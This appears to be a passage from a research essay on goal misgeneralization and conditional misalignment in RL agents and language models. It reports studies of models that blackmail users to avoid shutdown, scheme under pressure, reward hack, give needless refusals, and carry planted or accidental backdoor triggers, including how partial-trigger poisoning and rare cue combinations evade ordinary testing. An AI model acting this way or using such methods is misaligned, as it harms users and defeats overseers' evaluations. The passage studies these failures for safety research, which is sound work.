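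Each of these mistakes involves at most two features, but the table cannot show how common such mistakes are. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and an experimenter who wants a clear demonstration will also choose simple features.

Some independent support comes from image classifiers that were accidentally trained to use a single misleading feature. Shah and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia detector that was more likely to report the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients.

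Even a system that can learn only additive values may go badly wrong. In an example that Shah and colleagues constructed, an assistant learns how much Alice cares about the cost of a flight, the number of stops and flying at night. It sees her make two choices, each from three flights:

| | Cost | Stops | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: chosen | 7 | 0 | yes |
| First choice: rejected | 4 | 1 | yes |
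| First choice: rejected | 8 | 1 | no |
| Second choice: chosen | 8 | 0 | yes |
| Second choice: rejected | 5 | 1 | yes |
| Second choice: rejected | 7 | 1 | no |

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain her two choices equally well, because both times she took the only nonstop flight. An assistant that learned those weights would book flights as if Alice liked paying more and flying at night.

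### Why an agent learns one feature and not the other

The minimum-degree interpolator splits its weight evenly between two features that always coincide, but the agents in these experiments mostly pursued one of them. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier, for example because it depends on simpler features or brings rewards more often. Moving right is easier than finding a coin because it requires only one action and the agent doesn't have to recognize the coin.

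Two parts of the same agent can learn to rely on different features. In the CoinRun agents' training, the coin, the end wall and rightward movement went together. The agents had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward during training. Koch and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times the agent got that far.

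An agent may learn a feature that its developers hadn't considered. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate why the maze agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the lines invisible about half of the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible.

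Most of the researchers' first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of the same agents preferred the line when it was green. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent could therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking only at the green channel, where a green line stands out as well as a yellow gem does. Another agent might look only at the red channel, where the green line does not stand out.

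To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. When given a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, although many had no strong preference. An agent's preference for green over red explained 56 per cent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was thus largely a preference for one colour channel over another.

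The agents in each group differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training mazes. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. When two features always appear together in training, which one an agent learns to pursue can therefore depend on chance, and testing one agent may not show how another trained the same way would behave.

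### 298 agents and 276 pairs of objects

The early experiments show that agents can attach value to the wrong feature. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young tried to predict which feature agents will value and how strongly.

Brown and Young trained agents in small random mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They first trained 12 agents, each with a different object as its only goal. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents with two goals in succession. Another 190 agents had a second, worthless object in the maze during at least one stage of training, for a total of 298.

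For the tests, Brown and Young added one new colour, green, and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require these choices to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score using the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. In this system, the difference between two objects' scores determines how often one should be chosen over the other. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs.

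This result shows that the agents behaved as if each object had a fairly stable value, but not that the value was additive, because a separate score for each object can represent any interaction between colour and shape.

To see what the agents valued, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that shared a feature:

- **Shape usually mattered more than colour.** Crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.
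- **Old values persisted.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds.
- **Old values blocked new ones.** An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Black had the weakest effect of any colour. The maze walls were also black, so every maze contained black areas that gave no reward. The walls probably separated colour from reward and left shape as the better guide, much as random placement helped with the coin.

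Persistence matters because developers usually train an AI system in several stages. When a second stage rewards something the system already values, training puts little pressure on it to learn anything else about the new goal. Brown and Young observed that some agents' performance did not fall when the goal changed, because the new object had a feature the agents were already pursuing.

### Latent policy gradients, step by step

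To explain these patterns, Brown and Young introduced latent policy gradients, a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Instead of examining the agent's 4.8 million parameters, it simulates the training of a much simpler learner with ten adjustable numbers:

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red and a 1 for cross.
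2. Give the simple learner ten hidden numbers, w, and convert them into values for the ten features with a table of weights, S. The value of an object is V = φ·Sw, which is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. Turn values into choices. An agent alone with one object reaches it with probability p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ), where v is the object's value. With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second or neither are proportional to eᵛ¹, eᵛ² and 1.
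4. Simulate each stage of training by repeatedly adjusting w in the direction that most increases p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The term h(p) is largest when the outcome is most uncertain, so a larger τ keeps the simulated agent further from perfect success.
5. Start each new stage with the w that the last one produced, and use the final w to predict the agent's choices between all pairs of objects.
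6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to improve them, and repeat.

The last step fits only 57 numbers, and all 298 agents share them.

When there is no second object in training, the mathematics is simple. Each adjustment moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and the adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is 1.43, at which the simulated agent reaches its goal about 81 per cent of the time. If w starts at zero, training on a goal φ gives any other object φ′ the value

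V(φ′) = (1/τ) × (φ′·Mφ)/(φ·Mφ), where M = SSᵀ.

The diagonal entries of M are learning speeds, such as 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. The other entries measure confusion between features, which is how much training on one feature affects the value of another. For example, the entry for diamond and circle is 1.3, so training on diamonds also makes circles more attractive.

The formula shows how an agent divides its value between two aliased features. For a red cross, M gives red 4.1 units and cross 8.5 units after allowing for confusion between them, so about a third of the value goes to the colour and two thirds to the shape. The table shows the same calculation for other goals.

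| Training goal | Share of value on colour | Share of value on shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Blue ring | 44% | 56% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |

If both features were equally salient, meaning that the agent learned them equally fast, each would get half the value, as in the minimum-degree interpolator. Salience therefore determines how the value is split between the features when interaction order does not. The calculation also reproduces the difference between the agents trained on the red cross and the red diamond.

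Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. After training on a red diamond, red has 56 per cent of the target value. That training also slightly lowered the value of crosses, so a red cross starts the next stage with 42 per cent of the target. Training then adds only the remaining 58 per cent, divided between red and cross in the usual proportions. The table gives the results for both orders of training, as percentages of the target value.

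| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 75 | 72 |
| Cross | 67 | 25 | 58 |
| Diamond | −4 | 42 | 28 |

In this calculation, an agent that has just trained on red crosses values diamonds more than crosses, so it would choose a red diamond over the red cross. The agent values crosses more than twice as much when it trains on them first. Brown and Young observed a similar order effect in the real agents when the two goals shared a feature. They note that their model resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning, in which a cue that already predicts food prevents an animal from learning about a new cue presented with it.

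### How much of the learned value was additive

Brown and Young's comparison of models allows an estimate of how much the agents' values depended on interactions between colour and shape. Their loss measures the gap between predicted and observed choices, and is zero when the prediction is perfect.

| Model | Numbers fitted | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Latent policy gradients, last training stage only | 57 | 0.2041 |
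| Latent policy gradients, no confusion between features | 12 | 0.1765 |
| The same, with pairwise interactions | 67 | 0.1605 |
| Latent policy gradients, ignoring the order of stages | 57 | 0.1534 |
| Latent policy gradients, full version | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Best additive values for each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| Best separate value for each object, for each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

The values in the last two rows are fitted directly to each agent's choices, not predicted from training, to find the lowest loss that any model of that type could achieve. Giving every object its own value reduces the loss from 0.3679 to 0.0921, an improvement of 0.2758. Making each object's value the sum of a colour value and a shape value achieves 0.2432 of this improvement, or 88 per cent. This percentage is calculated from Brown and Young's figures; they do not report it.

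Interactions between colour and shape could add at most the other 12 per cent. Some of that may reflect noise, because the model with a value for each object has more than twice as many parameters. That model still leaves a loss of 0.0921, whereas chance alone would leave only about 0.01 with 100 mazes for each pair. Most of the remaining loss must therefore come from choices that no fixed value for each object can explain. For example, an agent's attraction to one object may depend on which other object is present, which is also an interaction, but between objects instead of between the features of one object.

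Adding pairwise interactions to the version without confusion between features reduced the loss from 0.1765 to 0.1605. Allowing confusion instead reduced it further, to 0.1513, with ten fewer numbers to fit. The interaction terms also stopped helping when the comparison covered only which of the two objects an agent preferred, and not how often it reached neither. The loss was then 0.0856 with interactions, 0.0823 without them and 0.0750 for the full version. So the agents' preferences depended more on which features they confused than on particular combinations of colour and shape. Brown and Young did not test a model with both confusion and interactions, which might have done better.

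The full version was fitted only to agents with one training stage, but it also made useful predictions for agents with two, with a loss of 0.1851 compared with 0.3776 for uniform guessing. Using only the last stage raised the loss to 0.2041, so the earlier stage clearly mattered too. The order of the stages mattered much less on average, although it had large effects when two goals shared a feature.

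The experiment's design favoured an additive result. Each object had only two attributes, so no interaction within an object could exceed order two. Each stage of training rewarded a single object, and an agent could always succeed by adding a value for colour to a value for shape. Training never rewarded agents for reaching red crosses and blue rings but not red rings or blue crosses, which would have required an interaction. The 88 per cent figure therefore comes from a setting where additive values were enough, and it might be much lower for a goal with exceptions.

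Brown and Young also used only one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent. They found that shape usually outweighs colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite, and the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that such preferences can depend on image channels, backgrounds and chance. The salience figures therefore apply to these mazes and this kind of network. Developers would have to measure salience again for another system, and for a language model they would first have to find out which features it uses.

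## Values that change only in particular combinations of circumstances

Brown and Young never rewarded an agent for valuing an object in one setting and ignoring it in another. Language models can learn values that depend on the setting in this way. The best-studied examples come from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and no warning. On subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*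 (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

When training data contains harmful examples, developers can add harmless ones to try to prevent the model from misbehaving. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way can pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the harmful examples. They call this conditional misalignment.

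### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues used a language model to write poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the recipes were poisonous. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to cooking, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to three of these questions after training on the 20 per cent mixture.

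| Question | Ordinary version | Maritime version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do about boredom on a trip | 0% | 8.7% |

The same model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. In GPT-4.1, misaligned answers were less clearly limited to particular circumstances. The paper's main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions in any mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave them to several such questions even with 10 per cent poisonous recipes.

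Low-degree bias can explain these results simply. If the training data contain only poisonous fish recipes, every answer is harmful, so the lowest-order function that fits is a constant, "give harmful answers", which is emergent misalignment. Adding safe recipes for other dishes rules out the constant, and the next simplest function is a main effect, "give harmful answers when fish are involved". The narrow rule, "give harmful answers when the user wants a recipe and the dish contains fish", is a conjunction. Every training prompt about fish asks for a recipe, so the data fit the conjunction and the main effect equally well.

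This account explains why a fishing trip works as a cue, but not why fewer than one answer in ten was misaligned. The model's earlier training to be harmless probably still had a strong influence.

When a single feature of the prompt has a main effect on a model's behaviour, it enters the model's values through an interaction with a feature of the answer. For example, a model that usually avoids harm but is less averse to it in maritime settings could have the value function −h + ½hm, where h is 1 for a harmful answer, m is 1 in a maritime setting, and both are otherwise 0. The term ½hm has order two, even though the trigger is a single feature of the prompt, because the value of harm depends on the setting.

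### Insecure code with ordinary conversation

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models with and without a system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The prompt told the model to write its answer as a Python string inside a template, but the questions still had nothing to do with code.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, coding template | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, coding template |
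|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under the template even with only 5 per cent insecure code. Misalignment also rose when the prompt included a template for a web application, a list of Python variables to fill in, or a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The trigger therefore seems to be code in general, not the exact wording of one prompt.

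Harmless training after the insecure code worked much better, removing nearly all of the misalignment, but what remained still depended on the cue. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. Under the coding template it gave them 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without it, and mostly to two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none.

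### The average effect and the effect of the cue

The results in *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) allow a direct comparison of the two effects. Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. In some runs they added 20 per cent more examples, all ordinary requests with harmless answers. They then asked the model general questions, either alone or after a sentence describing the user's situation in the relevant field. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

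| Field and added data | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue | Average | Effect of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, none | 36.0% | 63.4% | 49.7% | 27.4 points |
| Security, harmless examples | 1.9% | 18.9% | 10.4% | 17.0 points |
| Legal, none | 37.7% | 69.5% | 53.6% | 31.8 points |
| Legal, harmless examples | 2.9% | 41.9% | 22.4% | 39.0 points |
| Medical, none | 34.4% | 75.3% | 54.9% | 40.9 points |
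| Medical, harmless examples | 5.6% | 58.2% | 31.9% | 52.6 points |

Adding harmless examples lowered the average by 23 to 39 points. The effect of the cue fell by 10 points for security but rose by 7 for legal advice and 12 for medical advice. So the examples removed much of the average effect but left most of the dependence on context.

The size of any interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Percentages cannot fall below zero, which limits how far harmless data can lower a rate that is already small. Measured in odds, the cue's effect grew in all three fields when harmless examples were added. The cue multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by between 3 and 6 without those examples, and by 12 for security, 24 for legal advice and 23 for medical advice with them.

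These figures are approximate. The questions without a cue included extra formatting variants, so the two sets of questions were not identical. The rates also cover only coherent answers, and about 40 per cent of the answers to cued questions were incoherent when the model had no added data.

Mai and Kaczér tested their explanation by supplying the missing combination. They replaced half of the harmless examples with copies of the other half, adding a sentence about the user's situation from the training prompts to each copy and leaving the answers unchanged. The effect of the cue fell to 1.4 points for security, 4.4 for legal advice and 6.8 for medical advice, although the model still gave bad advice when users asked for advice in those fields.

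### How harmless data can create a trigger

Harmless data can also make a model's behaviour depend on context in a way that the harmful data alone would not. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the criterion used to grade its work. Each example had an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when not asked.

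After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 per cent of general questions under the inoculation prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. The researchers then trained it on a mixture in which 80 per cent of the examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7 per cent under the inoculation prompt but was 4.5 per cent under the ordinary prompt.

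Clarke and colleagues' proposed explanation is a case of aliasing. In the reward-hacking examples, the task and the inoculation prompt always occur together, so the model could associate the bad behaviour with either. The researchers assume that the task is the stronger signal and therefore easier for the model to use. General questions do not involve that task, so the behaviour does not appear in the answers. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which makes the prompt the better explanation for the behaviour.

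They express this as a regression with two features, the task and the trigger. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger occurs without the task is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ is the number of harmful examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the harmful ones. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists putting weight on the task and on the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 harmful examples alone gives L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76.

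An experiment of the same size gave a similar result. One copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the second copy answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered other users in German. The theory's constants were chosen for illustration, so the close match is not a test of the theory. The theory also doesn't explain why enough harmful examples can transmit a trait without any clean data.

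### A trigger with two parts

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. No single answer identifies Hitler, since many people like Wagner, but the 90 together do. The questions all asked for an unusual format, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples that did not. With the format, the model called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when asked its name, and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of general questions. It behaved normally otherwise. The format was the only trigger, so the change in behaviour did not depend on a combination of circumstances.

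The same paper introduces inductive backdoors, in which a model infers a trigger and its associated behaviour without seeing the two together in training. For example, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous Terminator. The new situation has order one because it needs only an unfamiliar date.

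Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an inoculation prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When a question used the special format without a system prompt, seven of the ten resulting models called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. When the format and the inoculation prompt appeared together, the rate was close to 100 per cent. Without the format, the researchers found no unusual behaviour.

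The value changes almost only when two features occur together. If the rates for the four combinations of these features are 0, 0, 0 and 100 per cent, each feature has a main effect of 50 points, but testing either feature without the other would show almost no effect.

System prompts that differed from the one used in training could also bring out the Hitler persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so in up to 90 per cent of answers from some models and in none from others. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought out the persona, even though it means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. The models may have been responding to the prompts' vocabulary or topic.

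### Unplanned triggers in uneven training data

Researchers designed all of these training sets to contain harmful or peculiar examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for triggers that developers had created by accident. Post-training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant, uses many separate collections of data, each meant to teach one behaviour. Any feature that happens to distinguish one collection from the others can become a cue for that collection's behaviour. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

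The causes are easiest to find in Tülu 3, because its developers published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85 per cent of these uses are in a single coding collection. The model sometimes responds to formally worded prompts with code that nobody requested.

Tülu 3 learned to correct false claims from another collection. About 250 of its examples contain a question about when someone invented something they did not invent, such as James Watt and the aeroplane. The model also learned to reject true claims of the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Let q be 1 for questions of this form and t be 1 if the claim is true. The intended rule is to reject a claim when q − qt is 1. Because t was always 0 in these examples, rejecting a claim whenever q is 1 fit them equally well. The agent that collected useless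 keys made the same kind of mistake.

Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims. Either change reduced the wrong rejections, and the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims.

Missing context can cause harm even if every training example is right. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports on models that learned behaviour suited to one context and then applied it in another where it was inappropriate. The models had learned a main effect, although the intended value depended on context. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent in tests about gender equality, and from at most 2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent in tests about privacy.

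### Counting the features in each trigger

The table counts the features a prompt must contain. Each order is one higher in the underlying values, because the harmfulness of the answer is also a feature.

| Training data | What brings out the behaviour | Features of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes and safe recipes | Fish or the sea | 1 |
| Insecure code and ordinary conversation | Code | 1 |
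| Number lists for Michael and for other users | The name Michael | 1 |
| Hitler's biography in an unusual format | The format | 1 |
| The same, with an inoculation prompt | The format and a related system prompt | 2 |
| Corrections of false claims about inventions | The form of the question | 1 |

None of these triggers needs three features, but attackers can plant longer ones. Clarke and colleagues describe attacks in which some training examples pair only part of the trigger with a normal answer, so that the model misbehaves only when the whole trigger is present. The use of such examples fits the idea that models would otherwise rely on fewer features than the attacker intended.

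The counts could be too low, because researchers usually add one cue to a fixed set of questions and average the results, and the question itself may be a further condition. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. With a web-application template, misalignment rose clearly only on a question about gender roles. The increase may require both the template and the topic, or their effects may add on an underlying scale, if the model was already closer to a misaligned answer on that topic.

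Estimates could also be too high or too low when a cue contains several features at once. For the teaching models, a prompt that mentioned a class, left a space for the answer and stated a legitimate purpose produced 7.1 per cent misaligned answers. Nobody removed these parts one at a time to find out which were necessary.

The automatic search that Murray and colleagues used has a similar limitation. It builds prompts from up to five attributes, such as "uses formal language", keeps the prompts that produce the worst failures, and makes their attributes more likely to appear in the next round. Because it weights each attribute separately, it can find failures that need several attributes without showing how many are necessary. A separate tool traces each failure to the one attribute that most often accompanied the behaviour in training, so it reports a single attribute even if the real trigger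 is a combination.

### Crossing goals, threats and pressure

Studies of language-model agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, have varied more than one circumstance at a time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the previous year in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Those experiments varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was going to replace the model. Either circumstance alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, so the trigger was closer to "goal conflict or threat" than to a combination of the two.

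In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) crossed a long-term goal with pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement. They measured scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, in 400 scenarios.

| Long-term goal | Pressure | Share of runs with scheming |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 22–32% |
| no | yes | 2–8.5 points higher than with neither |
| yes | no | 74–81% |
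| yes | yes | little higher than with the goal alone |

The goal therefore added more than 42 points in every model with a reported figure, while pressure added little whether or not the goal was present, which means the two effects are roughly additive.

The results probably overstate the effect of the goal, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint. Some of the scheming recorded without a goal may also be false alarms by the language model that judged the runs. Compared with human judgements, it caught every case of scheming, but its accuracy and precision were both 83.03 per cent. These figures are compatible only if it also flagged every run without scheming in the sample. The researchers say that their rates do not estimate how often scheming occurs in real use.

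The study cannot rule out higher-order interactions. Besides goal and pressure, the researchers varied the detail of hints and the type of monitoring, which had three settings each. That makes 36 possible combinations, but they tested only seven set-ups, one of them with two types of monitoring.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested a much fuller grid in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They combined 14 goals with 18 harmful acts and asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to choose, in each of the 252 cases, between committing the act and losing the goal. They scored each case by the log-odds of choosing harm, which is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers.

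The researchers first asked the model to compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal a level of importance and each harm a level of severity. They then used these levels to predict the model's choices in cases left out of the fit.

| Prediction from | Variance explained in new cases |
|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | 23% |
| Severity of the harm | 30% |
| Importance and severity, added | 56% |
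| The same, with their interaction | 59% |
| A separate effect for each goal and each harm, added | 81% |
| The same, with one pattern of interaction | 89% |

An additive model in which each goal and each harm has its own effect explains about four fifths of the variance. One pattern of interaction explains another 8 percentage points, so the goal changed the effect of some harms more than others. The remaining 11 per cent could come from noise or from more complicated interactions between goal and harm. As with Brown and Young's 88 per cent, each case had only two attributes, so interactions among three or more were impossible.

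Placing 94 of these conflicts in a fictional story made the model more likely to refuse, by a roughly constant amount on the log-odds scale. The model chose harm in 48 per cent of cases when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74 per cent when it had to call a tool. When it had to find the relevant facts in a simulated mailbox, the rate was 3 per cent, but in 84 per cent of those runs it neither committed the act nor refused. A low rate of harm in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse once it understood the conflict.

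### Why ordinary tests miss these values

Conditional misalignment is hard to detect because ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains a coding template, and a model gives misaligned answers to 22.3 per cent of those prompts and to no others. An evaluator who draws prompts at random would need about 13,400 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If the trigger required two independent cues, each as rare as the template, the evaluator would need about 13.4 million.

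Sampling more answers to the same questions does not solve this problem. The standard test for emergent misalignment takes 100 answers to each of eight questions, so its 800 answers cover only the combinations of features in eight prompts. Developers can add cues from the harmful training examples to the questions if they know which examples were harmful, but Dubiński and colleagues point out that they are otherwise unlikely to guess the right cues.

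Experiments with planted triggers show that models can learn such dependences, but reveal little about how often they arise unplanned. Murray and colleagues searched for unplanned failures and found them in every model they tested, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2025. Many persisted when the prompts were reworded, with average failure rates usually in the tens of per cent. But the search selects the worst prompts it can find, so its success rate does not measure how often users meet such failures. Most of the failures were also mistakes of helpfulness, such as needless refusals, rather than harmful goals.

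Dubiński and colleagues cite a case closer to real development, from Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning also became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. Nobody had planted a cue, and a single feature, whether the model is chatting or acting, can describe the difference between the two kinds of test.

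## Whether the remaining failures concentrate in high-order combinations

The models that MacDiarmid and colleagues studied stopped misbehaving in chat-like tests after safety training but continued in some agentic ones. Results like this suggest a general prediction: the more developers correct a system, the more its remaining failures will depend on unusual combinations of circumstances. The argument runs as follows:

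1. Intended values contain some high-order terms, and these terms matter.
2. Training data lack high-order combinations far more often than low-order ones.
3. Learners often give the wrong value to a combination they have not seen.
4. Developers find and correct low-order errors first.
5. So most of the failures that remain have a high order.

"High-order" here means involving three or more features. Everyday moral exceptions seem to need terms of up to about order four, and no recorded software failure has needed more than six conditions, so the argument does not depend on combinations of ten or fifteen features.

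### How many high-order terms to expect

In Li's experiments, interactions were less often active at higher orders, but the number of possible terms rises faster than the activity rate falls. The table applies Li's rates to 20 yes/no features, with ranges from Li's confidence intervals.

| Order | Possible terms | Share active | Active terms | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 41% | 8 | 7–9 |
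| 2 | 190 | 11% | 21 | 17–27 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 6.8% | 78 | 51–112 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 2.8% | 136 | 39–344 |

On these figures, 88 per cent of the active terms up to order four would be third- or fourth-order, but many of them could be false positives. At an error rate of 5 per cent, chance alone would make 242 four-way terms look active, more than the 136 in the table. Li's data suggest that the true error rate was much lower, perhaps 0.5 per cent, which would produce about 24 false positives.

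Extrapolation is a bigger problem, because most of Li's experiments had only three or four features, which researchers had often chosen because they mattered. Li's heredity rates provide a check on the two-way figure. If eight of the 20 features have active main effects, then 28 pairs contain two of those features, 96 contain one and 66 contain none. Applying Li's rates of 33, 4.5 and 0.48 per cent to these groups gives 14 active pairs instead of 21. If only four features have active main effects, the total falls to about five. The three-way and four-way figures are probably at least as sensitive to the assumed number of active main effects.

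A single four-way exception matters if ignoring it would be disastrous, so the argument doesn't require many of them. Li's rates make it plausible that four-way terms exist among 20 features, but they cannot establish how many there are or how many concern anything important.

### How often training data contain a combination

A large data set can cover high-order combinations well if its features are balanced and independent. Suppose that 10,000 examples have 20 yes/no features, each present in half of the examples. Each joint setting of six features appears about 10,000/2⁶ = 156 times, and each joint setting of ten features appears about ten times. Most settings are missing only at order 14 and above, even though the examples contain fewer than 1 per cent of the million or so complete combinations.

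Rare features change the result. The table shows how many of the 10,000 examples would contain every feature in a given set, if the features are independent.

| Each feature present in | One feature | Two | Three | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 625 | 156 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 400 | 80 | 16 | 0.64 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

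If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, the data almost certainly contain any given pair, but there is a 29 per cent chance that they lack a given triple and a 94 per cent chance that they lack a given quadruple. A developer could easily overlook this, because the data would still cover about 87 per cent of four-way settings. Most of those settings are common because they include several absent features.

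Order therefore matters mainly because each additional rare feature makes a combination rarer. A single feature that occurs once in 100,000 cases appears less often in training data than a combination of six common ones.

Correlation between features can leave combinations of any order uncovered, as it did for clinicians without consent, but it can also improve coverage, because rare features that tend to occur together appear in combination more often. Suppose one case in 20 is a crisis in which each feature has an 80 per cent chance of being present, and the features are rare enough elsewhere to keep their overall frequency at 5 per cent. The 10,000 examples would then contain a given quadruple about 205 times, compared with 0.06 times if the features were independent.

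NIST has published the coverage of several test suites that engineers designed by conventional methods:

| Test suite | 2-way | 3-way | 4-way | 5-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft control | 94.0% | 83.1% | 66.8% | 53.6% |
| Spacecraft component control | 96.2% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 65.8% |
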